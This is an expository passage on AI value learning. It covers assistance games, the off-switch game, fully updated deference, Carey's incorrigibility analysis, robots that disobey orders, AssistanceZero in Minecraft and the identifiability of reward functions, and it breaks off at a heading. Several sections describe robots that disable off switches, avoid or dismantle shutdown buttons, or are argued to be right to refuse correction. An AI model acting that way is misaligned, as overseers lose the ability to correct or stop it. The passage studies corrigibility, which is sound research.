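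Szabo and Modgil prove that adjusting credences separately for each action can make a robot reject an option that scores highest under every theory. In their example, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under one theory, and they score 4 and 3 under a second. The adjusted credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The weighted average is therefore 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right. They defend this as a version of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. At Berkeley, for example, women had higher admission rates than men department by department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into.

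The comparison may count against them, since the departmental figures at Berkeley were the better guide to how the university treated women. The reversal also depends on an arbitrary choice. Adding 3 to both of the first theory's scores changes none of its preferences, but it changes the averages to 4 and 3 in favour of the left room.

A Bayesian would treat the robot's uncertainty about how long the blockade will last as a reason to doubt a prediction, since it doesn't make the patients' lives matter less. Suppose the insulin has a 30% chance of being needed and saving it is worth nothing otherwise. The left room's scores fall from 1 and 4 to 0.3 and 1.2, while the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The left room now averages 0.66 and the right room 1.2. The robot still saves the patient, but it no longer overrules a unanimous verdict, because the right room now scores higher under the second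 theory too.

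## Why uncertainty about values can make a machine accept correction

A machine that averages over possible values acts as decisively as one that is certain once no more evidence is coming. But people can supply more evidence by answering questions, giving orders or reaching for the off switch. A machine that treats these acts as evidence about what it should do has a reason to let people correct it.

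### The assistance game

An *assistance game* is a model in which a human and a robot share the human's reward function but only the human knows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build it by extending the Markov decision process to two players. The reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ depends on the state, both players' actions, and a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the human wants, such as how much the parents mind noise. At the start, $\theta$ is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, and only the human sees the result. At every step, both players act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward, which the robot can't observe.

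Standard IRL assumes a person who acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently shows a watching robot how to make that cup, but not where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. In an assistance game, the human has a reason to show the robot these things, because the two share a reward and will earn more of it if the robot knows more. The robot likewise has a reason to ask what a button with a steam symbol does. Nobody has to program in the teaching or the asking, because both follow from the shared reward.

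Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove with a small example that expert behaviour isn't always the best way to teach a robot. A human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts out treating every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The combined total is then 51 for any $\theta$, compared with $92(1-\theta)$ for only staples and $92\theta$ for only paperclips,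 so one of each is the best choice whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

They also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, where a program played the human and steered a robot across a grid. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstration designed to teach also visited another area with high rewards. Across 500 random reward functions, robots that saw the teaching demonstrations lost less reward when they later acted alone.

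Computing the best pair of policies is difficult because each player's best move depends on how the other will interpret it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the problem by proving that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its posterior over $\theta$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) then introduced a method that needs exponentially less computation because it uses the fact that the human already knows everything the robot is trying to learn. The method also allows for humans who make mistakes.

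The best pair of policies still assumes the two players have coordinated in advance, but nobody can program the human. Some versions also assume that the human can see the robot's probabilities. Li, Shi and colleagues drop this assumption in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* and model a human who estimates the robot's beliefs from its actions and teaches accordingly. Their method fails if the human acts too randomly for the robot to learn from.

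### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used an assistance game to study whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot has a plan and can do one of three things. It can carry out the plan at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can propose the plan and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

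Suppose a household robot is about to cut down an old apple tree. It assigns a probability of 0.6 that the parents want this, in which case the act is worth 10, and 0.4 that they don't, in which case it is worth $-10$. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. If the robot waits for the parents to decide, and they always decide correctly, the expected value is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, where 0 is the value of leaving the tree alone. The robot should wait, because the parents will stop it in the cases where cutting down the tree would do harm.

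Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot gives some probability to both the act being good and the act being bad. As with checking where to deliver a sandwich, this is because free information can't lower the expected value of a decision. But the human's choice has to carry information. If lightning cut the robot's power 40% of the time, regardless of whether the parents wanted the tree gone, leaving itself exposed to lightning would be worth only $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, and the robot should protect itself.

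People also make mistakes. If the parent makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, the robot cuts down a tree they want gone with probability $0.6(1-e)$ and one they want to keep with probability $0.4e$. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when $e$ reaches 0.4. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it can tolerate:

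| Probability that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | $6.0 - 10e$ | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | $9.0 - 10e$ | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | $9.9 - 10e$ | 0.01 |

The last column is always the probability that the act is bad. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should therefore wait only if the parent is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that is completely certain should wait only for a human who never errs. Ignorance counts as error here, so a careful parent who doesn't know that the tree is diseased may have a high $e$.

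Unequal stakes change the threshold. If wrongly cutting down the tree were worth $-500$, a robot that was 99% sure it should cut would expect 4.9 from acting and $9.9 - 14.9e$ from waiting. It should wait even for a parent who errs almost a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where the machine should not defer, a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach.

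For a robot whose beliefs about the act's worth $U$ form a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they derive the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the act go ahead when it is worth $U$, $\pi'$ is the slope of that function, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the gain from the human being more likely to allow better acts. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. If the human makes no mistakes and $\mu = 2$, the advantage is 3.07 when $\sigma = 10$, 0.17 when $\sigma = 2$, and 0.008 when $\sigma = 1$. The advantage never quite disappears, but when $\sigma = 1$ even a slight downside to interrupting someone would outweigh it.

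Later work relaxed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, include a cost for sending messages and several models of limited human rationality. They find that a machine must still be uncertain about the human's utility if it is not to disable its off switch.

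Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that making a robot more uncertain made it easier to correct but less useful. A robot that has no idea what the parents want, for example, can't pick a sensible plan to propose. The simulated robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

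### Fully updated deference

Uncertainty makes the robot defer, but learning reduces uncertainty. Once the robot has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. This objection is called the *problem of fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response to Russell's group at Berkeley from MIRI, the research institute associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

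The problem can arise before the robot has learned anything. Suppose the parent errs 5% of the time, so waiting for a decision about the tree is worth 5.5. The robot could instead disable its off switch, read the family's messages, and find out with 99% reliability whether they want the tree gone. This plan is worth 5.9, or 5.7 if reading the messages uses up 0.2. The robot therefore does better by preventing correction now, because it expects to know more than the parent later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective. Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that can't learn anything from people gains nothing by deferring to them.

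Defenders of assistance games reply that the robot in this example is right to refuse correction. It errs 1% of the time and the parent 5%, so the family is more likely to get what it wants if the robot decides. Similarly, parents aren't failing a toddler when they don't obey a wish, made in a tantrum, that they would go away for ever. On this view, refusing correction does harm only if the robot is wrong about people's values, and then the fault lies in its prior or its model of humans.

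Critics can accept all of this and still object, because people want an off switch precisely in case the designers got the prior wrong. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI programmed to satisfy human preferences. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but isn't quite sure which colour that is. It may ask sensible questions about colour, but if none of its hypotheses includes people who don't want the paperclips, it can only interpret an order to stop as a mistake.

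Another reply is that full updating may be a long way off. Until then the robot has a lot to learn and good reason to accept correction, and researchers can use the time to improve its prior and its model of people. This reply is plausible if a bad prior causes visible trouble early. The delay offers less protection if the robot's hypotheses fit people's everyday behaviour well and go wrong only in situations nobody has yet seen. Either way, designers still have to specify a prior that leads to the right values. The off-switch result shows only that a machine with such a prior would accept correction while correction was still useful.

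### When the robot's own model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines whether the robot stays *corrigible* when its program contains an error. Corrigible roughly means that the robot accepts correction and doesn't try to prevent it.

The robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth either 2 or $-50$, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct and can give orders. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot scores the bad outcome at 54 instead of $-50$. The robot then rates the risky option higher whatever the human wants, and no order can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the error coincides with the bad outcome, the human loses 50. These cases lower the average value to the human by 2.5, which is more than the other cases add.

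An ordinary off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects 2 or 54 from carrying on and 0 from stopping, so it believes stopping is never the best choice. It therefore treats an order to shut down as a random mistake and learns nothing from it about what the human wants. The theorem from the off-switch game doesn't apply, because it assumes the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct.

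Carey then tries several repairs. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe option and shut down any robot that disobeys. This yields a payoff of 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the place where the button works, a faulty robot will do so. Programmers could add a large reward for shutting down, but then working robots would also shut down instead of doing their work.

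A subtler fix, based on Armstrong's idea of *utility indifference*, gives the robot as much utility for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. Trivial incentives then determine what it does. The robot lets people shut it down if avoiding the button takes slightly more effort than passing it, but takes the button apart if it has some small use for the parts.

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module that engineers can verify separately, in a robot that has no incentive to remove it. The mechanism shouldn't depend on the prior, the reward function and the rest of the program all being right. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't provide one. The sign error is an artificially simple case, and a bad enough bug could defeat any method. The argument is still persuasive, because engineers can check a few lines of shutdown code far more thoroughly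 than a prior over everything people might value.

### When a robot should disobey

The opposite worry is that a robot might obey too much. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives a series of orders and sometimes chooses badly. Suppose the parents have told the robot vacuum to stay quiet during every nap for a month, and then somebody taps "vacuum now" by accident during a nap. A robot that infers what they want from all their orders can work out that this one was probably a mistake.

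Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the human can always expect to do at least as well by acting on its posterior as by obeying every order. It does strictly better unless the human is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the robot followed most orders at first and fewer as it learned, until it followed only those that were best. When the human made more mistakes, the robot took longer to learn but eventually gained more from acting on its posterior.

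If the robot's model of human values is wrong, the advantage can turn into a loss. Suppose the parents care about the baby's sleep, but the robot's hypotheses cover only dust and electricity. The robot will then treat orders to stop during naps as random errors. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still learned what the human wanted. Designers who aren't sure what matters should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

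Milli and colleagues also found a reason not to use the full Bayesian method. A robot that used the single reward function that best fitted the orders, with no prior, obeyed the first order whenever any of its hypotheses could explain it. Its choices also didn't depend on its guess about how often the human errs. The Bayesian robot had neither property. They used the first property to build a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders without question and checks how many it would have followed if it had seen each one alone. If it would have refused too many, it concludes that its model is wrong and goes on obeying. This robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

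The test doesn't catch every error. Carey describes a robot that can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. It sees the human choose what looks like the same action every time, and predicts this perfectly. When the trial period ends, it starts performing the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders while its model still passes the test. Milli and colleagues don't claim complete protection. They recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, but eventually decide for themselves when to obey.

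### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human and an AI assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Only the human can see the plan. Each correct change earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations with ten types of block, including air, which gives the assistant over 20,000 possible actions.

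The first attempt used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves by trial and error. The assistant mostly learned to do nothing, because without knowing the plan it usually placed blocks wrongly and lost points. The best of several versions built about 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by simulating possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules and the winning conditions, but an assistant is given neither the goal nor the human's next actions. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict both. For every location in the grid, the network gives a probability for each type of block the plan might contain, and these probabilities serve as an approximate posterior over goals. AssistanceZero uses the network's predictions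 to simulate possible futures and picks actions that should help on average.

Training the assistant also required a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several models with them. After five minutes, real people had finished 42% of a house on average. A model close to Boltzmann rationality, the usual model of human behavior, had finished 96%, and a model that only imitated the recordings had finished 17%. The most realistic model combined imitation with planning and finished 44%. Training with the usual model would have taught the assistant to expect a partner far more efficient than a real person.

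They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training resembles that of language models. One learned to predict a builder's next action, much as code-completion tools predict the next line. The other started from that model and learned to imitate recordings of an expert human assistant, as chatbots learn from examples of good answers. With the simulated human and houses that the assistants had not seen in training, the averages were:

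| Assistant | House finished | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of blocks that people themselves had to place or break. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't include a full RLHF assistant, because RLHF usually compares single responses, and it is hard to judge whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up. So the results don't show whether AssistanceZero is better than RLHF.

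Participants were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Nobody had programmed this response. The assistant treated the broken block as evidence about the whole wall, as the theory predicts. But the experiment had no off switch, and the assistant could represent any arrangement of blocks a person might plan. The experiment therefore shows that assistance games can work on a large scale, but it does not address the objection about wrong priors.

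Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained like this would have a reason to ask what the user meant. The proposal relies on the simulated user behaving like a real one, and simulating people realistically took some work even when they were only stacking blocks.

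### Reading actions as deliberate signals

A robot can be impossible to correct even when its list of possible goals includes the right one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives the example of a human and a robot building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The low shape needs two more at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the next block and the robot places the last.

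A *literal* robot assumes, as standard IRL does, that the human acts as if alone. Someone who wants the low shape will put the block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape is equally likely to put it in either place. If the robot's prior for the low shape is $b$, then after seeing a block at the side its posterior is

$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With a prior of 0.2, the probability of the low shape rises to only 0.33, so the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts the last block on top. If the human puts their block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and puts the last block at the side. Either way, it builds the tall shape. Whenever the prior is below one third, nothing the human does will get them the low shape, however rational the robot believes them to be.

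The robot can fix this by interpreting the human's actions *pragmatically*, as signals chosen with the robot's reaction in mind. Choosing actions partly for what they teach is called *pedagogic* behaviour. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build up this reasoning in steps, starting with a human who ignores the robot and a literal robot that learns from that human. They then add a human who anticipates the literal robot's reaction, and finally a robot that expects this kind of human.

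In the example, each correctly placed block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The literal robot that the human anticipates follows the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, so it sometimes picks the worse option. With a prior of 0.2, someone who wants the tall shape expects 1.76 points from putting the block on top and 1.32 from putting it at the side. Someone who wants the low shape expects $-0.24$ and 0.68, respectively. The best action now depends on which shape the person wants, so a block at the side indicates the low shape. If the pragmatic robot assumes that the human is highly rational, its posterior for the low shape after seeing this approaches 1, whatever the prior.

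They prove that this one round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies in games that meet two conditions. Each goal must have best signals that no other goal shares, and sending them must not reduce the human's reward. The block task meets both conditions because someone who wants the tall shape can start at the top without losing any reward. The paperclip example fails the second because teaching slightly reduces the human's reward. The method is quick in games that meet both conditions, since the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and of actions on each side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested it on the block task by calculation, without human participants.

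The robot updates its beliefs faster when it assumes the human is more reliable. In the same example, a block at the side raises the probability of the low shape from 0.2 to 0.71 if the robot sets the human's $\beta$ at 5, but only to 0.31 if it sets it at 1. "Corrigible" has a narrower meaning here than in Carey's paper. The human can direct the robot to any goal on its list, but the result doesn't cover goals that aren't on the list or a robot that might disable its off switch.

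Earlier researchers worried that a pragmatic robot would do badly with people who aren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that such a robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, however accurate its model of the human is. This holds in the block example, but more control doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. Suppose the prior of 0.2 is right and people place their blocks without thinking about the robot. The literal robot always builds the tall shape and is wrong 20% of the time. A pragmatic robot that treats every block as a clear signal is wrong 40% of the time, because half of the people who want the tall shape happen to start at the side. Those people can start at the top next time, whereas people who want the low shape can never get it from the literal robot.

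## What behaviour cannot reveal

A robot can learn only what people's actions reveal, however well it interprets them. If it watches someone in a café for long enough, it can usually tell whether they prefer coffee or tea. But if the café serves a biscuit with every coffee and none with tea, no number of visits will show whether the person comes for the coffee or the biscuit. And if the café has run out of tea without the robot knowing, more visits will only add to its unfounded confidence that the person prefers coffee.

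More observation fixes only the shortage of data. The biscuit raises a problem of *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. The missing tea is a case of *misspecification*, where the assumed model of the human or the set of hypotheses doesn't match the truth.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Adding the same amount to every reward does not change what a person does. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ chooses coffee over tea 73% of the time whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 6 and 5. Models in which people always act optimally have a worse problem, because a reward function that gives 0 to everything makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. Boltzmann rationality avoids this because someone who valued everything equally would choose at random.

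Only the product of $\beta$ and the reward affects behaviour, so someone who values coffee at 2 and has a $\beta$ of 0.5 behaves exactly like someone who values it at 1 and has a $\beta$ of 1.

*Potential shaping* is harder to spot. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

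The person's reward rises by a state's potential when they enter the state and falls by the same amount when they leave. Over a whole route these changes cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting point, so the ranking of routes stays the same.

Suppose a man walks from his home to the street and then into a café, where the trip ends. Entering the café is worth 10, nothing else is worth anything, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the trip is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If the street is given a potential of 5 and everywhere else 0, stepping outside earns 4.5 and entering the café earns 5. The trip is still worth $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$, and stepping outside and turning back is still worth $4.5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0$. The man's behaviour is the same, but under the new reward function he appears to enjoy stepping outside nearly as much as entering the café.

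Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that fits a given policy. They assume a person who gets a small bonus for varying their actions, which leads to choices much like those of Boltzmann rationality. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus, the reward must have the form

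$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]$$

Here $v(s)$ is the total that the person expects from state $s$ onwards. Each choice of $v$ gives exactly one reward function that fits the behaviour, and it contains no information about which $v$ is right. On a grid of 100 squares with five actions, the reward function has 500 unknown numbers. The action probabilities in each square add up to one, so even a perfectly known policy gives only 400 independent constraints. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, however much behaviour the machine observes.

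### Watching people in more than one setting

Behaviour is ambiguous because an action's appeal combines its immediate reward with the value of what follows. A change of setting can separate the two. Suppose a second man has the same tastes as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. Stepping outside and turning back is still worth 0 to him under the original reward function, but under the altered one it is worth $4.5 - 0.5 \times 5 = 2$, so he should do it more often. Watching both men shows which reward function is right.

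Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in two settings with different discount factors or different effects of actions can determine the reward function up to a constant. This works if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that amounts to potential shaping in both settings. The condition usually holds when actions have varied enough effects. For the grid above, a change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same in both settings would have to satisfy 500 equations with 200 unknowns. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the condition that is easier to check.

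A deadline can also make it possible to infer the reward from one person's behaviour in one environment. Near the end of a task, little future remains, so behaviour reflects mainly immediate rewards, whereas earlier behaviour also reflects later ones. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which such behaviour determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward doesn't change over time and the value of the final state is known.

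In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh treat choosing the environments a person is observed in as part of the learning problem. They consider some ambiguity superficial, such as a constant added to every reward, and design algorithms to remove the rest. If the learner can put the person in any environment, the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

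These results are encouraging for engineers who can build simulators, but they depend on conditions that are rare in ordinary life. Two people who differ in patience usually differ in their tastes too. If the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in estimating behaviour cause large errors in the inferred reward. The theorems also assume exponential discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that all the main earlier results share this assumption, so they don't cover someone like Alice, who sets out for the vegetarian café and gives in at the donut shop.

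### Which ambiguities do harm

A machine doesn't always need to know the exact reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compared what different kinds of evidence leave open with what a machine needs for its task. The table gives some of their results for unlimited data, where the person's $\beta$ is known:

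| Evidence | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results | Yes |
| Comparisons of stretches of behaviour, with Boltzmann errors | Only the rewards of events that can't happen | Yes |
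| Comparisons without errors | How large the differences in reward are | Not always, if results depend on chance |

Comparisons with errors are more informative than comparisons without them. Someone who always picks coffee over tea, and tea over water, reveals only the order of their preferences, not whether they would take tea for certain over an even chance of coffee or water. If they mistakenly pick tea over coffee more often than water over tea, the machine can use those error rates to estimate how much more they value each drink than the next. But this works only if the errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly.

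The "yes" answers apply only when the machine acts in the environment where it learned. Suppose a drinks dispenser has a "surprise me" button that gives coffee or tea with equal probability, and someone's behaviour shows that pressing it is worth 5 to them on average. The coffee it gives could be worth 10 and the tea 0, or the other way round. If a new dispenser gives coffee 90% of the time, pressing the button is worth 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the odds of an action's results change in this way, the old data place no limit on that action's average reward in the new environment. Their proof lets the reward depend on both the action and its result. A designer who assumes that coffee is worth the same however it arrives could learn its value from the person's other purchases, but couldn't prove that assumption from the data.

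A household robot faces this problem even if it never leaves the parents' home. It may be unable to climb stairs, and it never gets tired. Because the same actions have different effects for the robot and the parents, the robot is mathematically in a different environment from theirs.

### Separating what people want from how they choose

All of these results assume that the machine knows how people turn values into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that takes in a reward function and produces a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The machine sees the policy $p(R)$ and has to infer both $R$ and $p$.

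Armstrong and Mindermann give the machine perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation, so further observation and new environments can't help. Suppose a woman makes coffee every morning. At least three pairs predict this perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function | Why she makes coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Coffee has the highest reward |
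| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Coffee has the lowest reward |
| Fixed habit: ignores the reward | 0 for everything | It is her habit |

The same construction works for any behaviour. Every reward function fits the observed policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy anyway. A machine that acts on one of these reward functions could do great damage if another is correct. Whatever policy it follows, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss. Averaging over reward functions doesn't help. If the machine gives equal probability to $R$ and $-R$, the average reward of every action is zero, so it has no basis for choosing between actions.

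Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle, Occam's razor, fails here. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, because one only has to run the planner on the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
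2. Each pair in the table takes only a few extra lines of code once one has a program for the behaviour. All three are therefore close to the minimum.
3. If the true pair is $(p, R)$, then reversing both the planner and the reward gives another pair that fits. This takes only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.
4. The true pair is probably more complex than those in the table, because it must specify every bias precisely. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and they seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine.

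A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program length. If the true pair needed 100 more bits than the fixed habit, the prior odds against it would be about $10^{30}$ to 1. No observation could change these odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

The first three steps are close to a proof, but they depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description, but they would need to know the true pair already. Step 4 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people's judgments of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. They also point to the long failure to find a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour. Even if step 4 is wrong, step 3 shows that simplicity alone can't identify the true pair.

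### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's values or rationality that no observation could establish. They compare this conclusion to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

Ordinary Bayesian IRL already makes such an assumption when it takes $\beta$ to be positive. If $\beta$ could equally well be 1 or $-1$, seeing someone choose coffee would leave the probability that they prefer it at 0.5, because an anti-rational person who prefers tea would make the same choice. So the theorem shows that the designer has to supply some assumptions, not that machines can't learn values.

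The designer must assume more in some cases than in others. It is hard to dispute that people get what they want more often than chance would predict, and this weak assumption rules out the anti-rational planner and the fixed habit. But it doesn't settle whether someone who smokes every day values smoking or lacks willpower. Programs that include named biases, such as the one that explained Alice's detour, can distinguish these explanations only because their designers have already decided what counts as a bias.

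Asking people what they want helps only under a further assumption, because speech is also behaviour. An anti-rational planner could make someone who hates coffee say "I prefer coffee". Learning from what people say therefore requires assuming that they mostly know what they want and say so. This assumption is reasonable for drinks, and it rules out the anti-rational planner. It is less reliable for the cases that were already hard, since people have blind spots about their own biases and may change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument.

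Another remedy is to copy the assumptions that people make about each other. The theorem applies to people too, yet they often agree about what someone else wants, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they share assumptions beyond simplicity. A machine could learn these from human judgments, which are probably the most practical source of normative assumptions. But the assumptions aren't the same everywhere. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Many biases could have been good strategies in our ancestors' environment, but using evolution as a seemingly more neutral standard would treat reproductive success as people's own goal, and most people don't want as many children as possible.

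A machine could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She may want to win money, or she may want to lose to Bob because she is attracted to him, and she calls his bet, which fits either motive. If she calculated from the cards that she would probably win, she wanted the money. If she judged from Bob's confidence that he had the better hand, she wanted to please him. But to tell which reasoning she used, someone would have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob, and that interpretation needs assumptions too.

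Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posed a related challenge called the *easy goal inference problem*. A machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in any situation, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano argued that this is still hard, because improving on human behaviour requires a model of human mistakes, and a table that predicts everything provides no test of that model.

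A wrong division of behaviour into values and mistakes may never lead to a wrong prediction, whereas a wrong law of physics eventually does. This weakens the optimistic argument that a machine could learn human values by studying people, much as physicists discovered the laws of nature or as we might come to understand the values of intelligent aliens. There may also be no single right division, because a person can resemble a committee whose members want different things and whose decisions depend on the options in front of it.

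Designers could avoid separating a person's values from their mistakes by having the machine predict what the person would decide after long reflection, which is a question about behaviour. They would then have to decide what counts as good reflection. This may be easier to agree on than what counts as a mistake, but it is still a normative assumption.

Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data with only mild assumptions. In 2019, one group looked for biases in demonstrations of many similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. In their 2026 paper on QVIRL, Bajgar and colleagues still assume Boltzmann rationality and describe IRL as generally underspecified even with many demonstrations.

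### Becoming confident in a false answer

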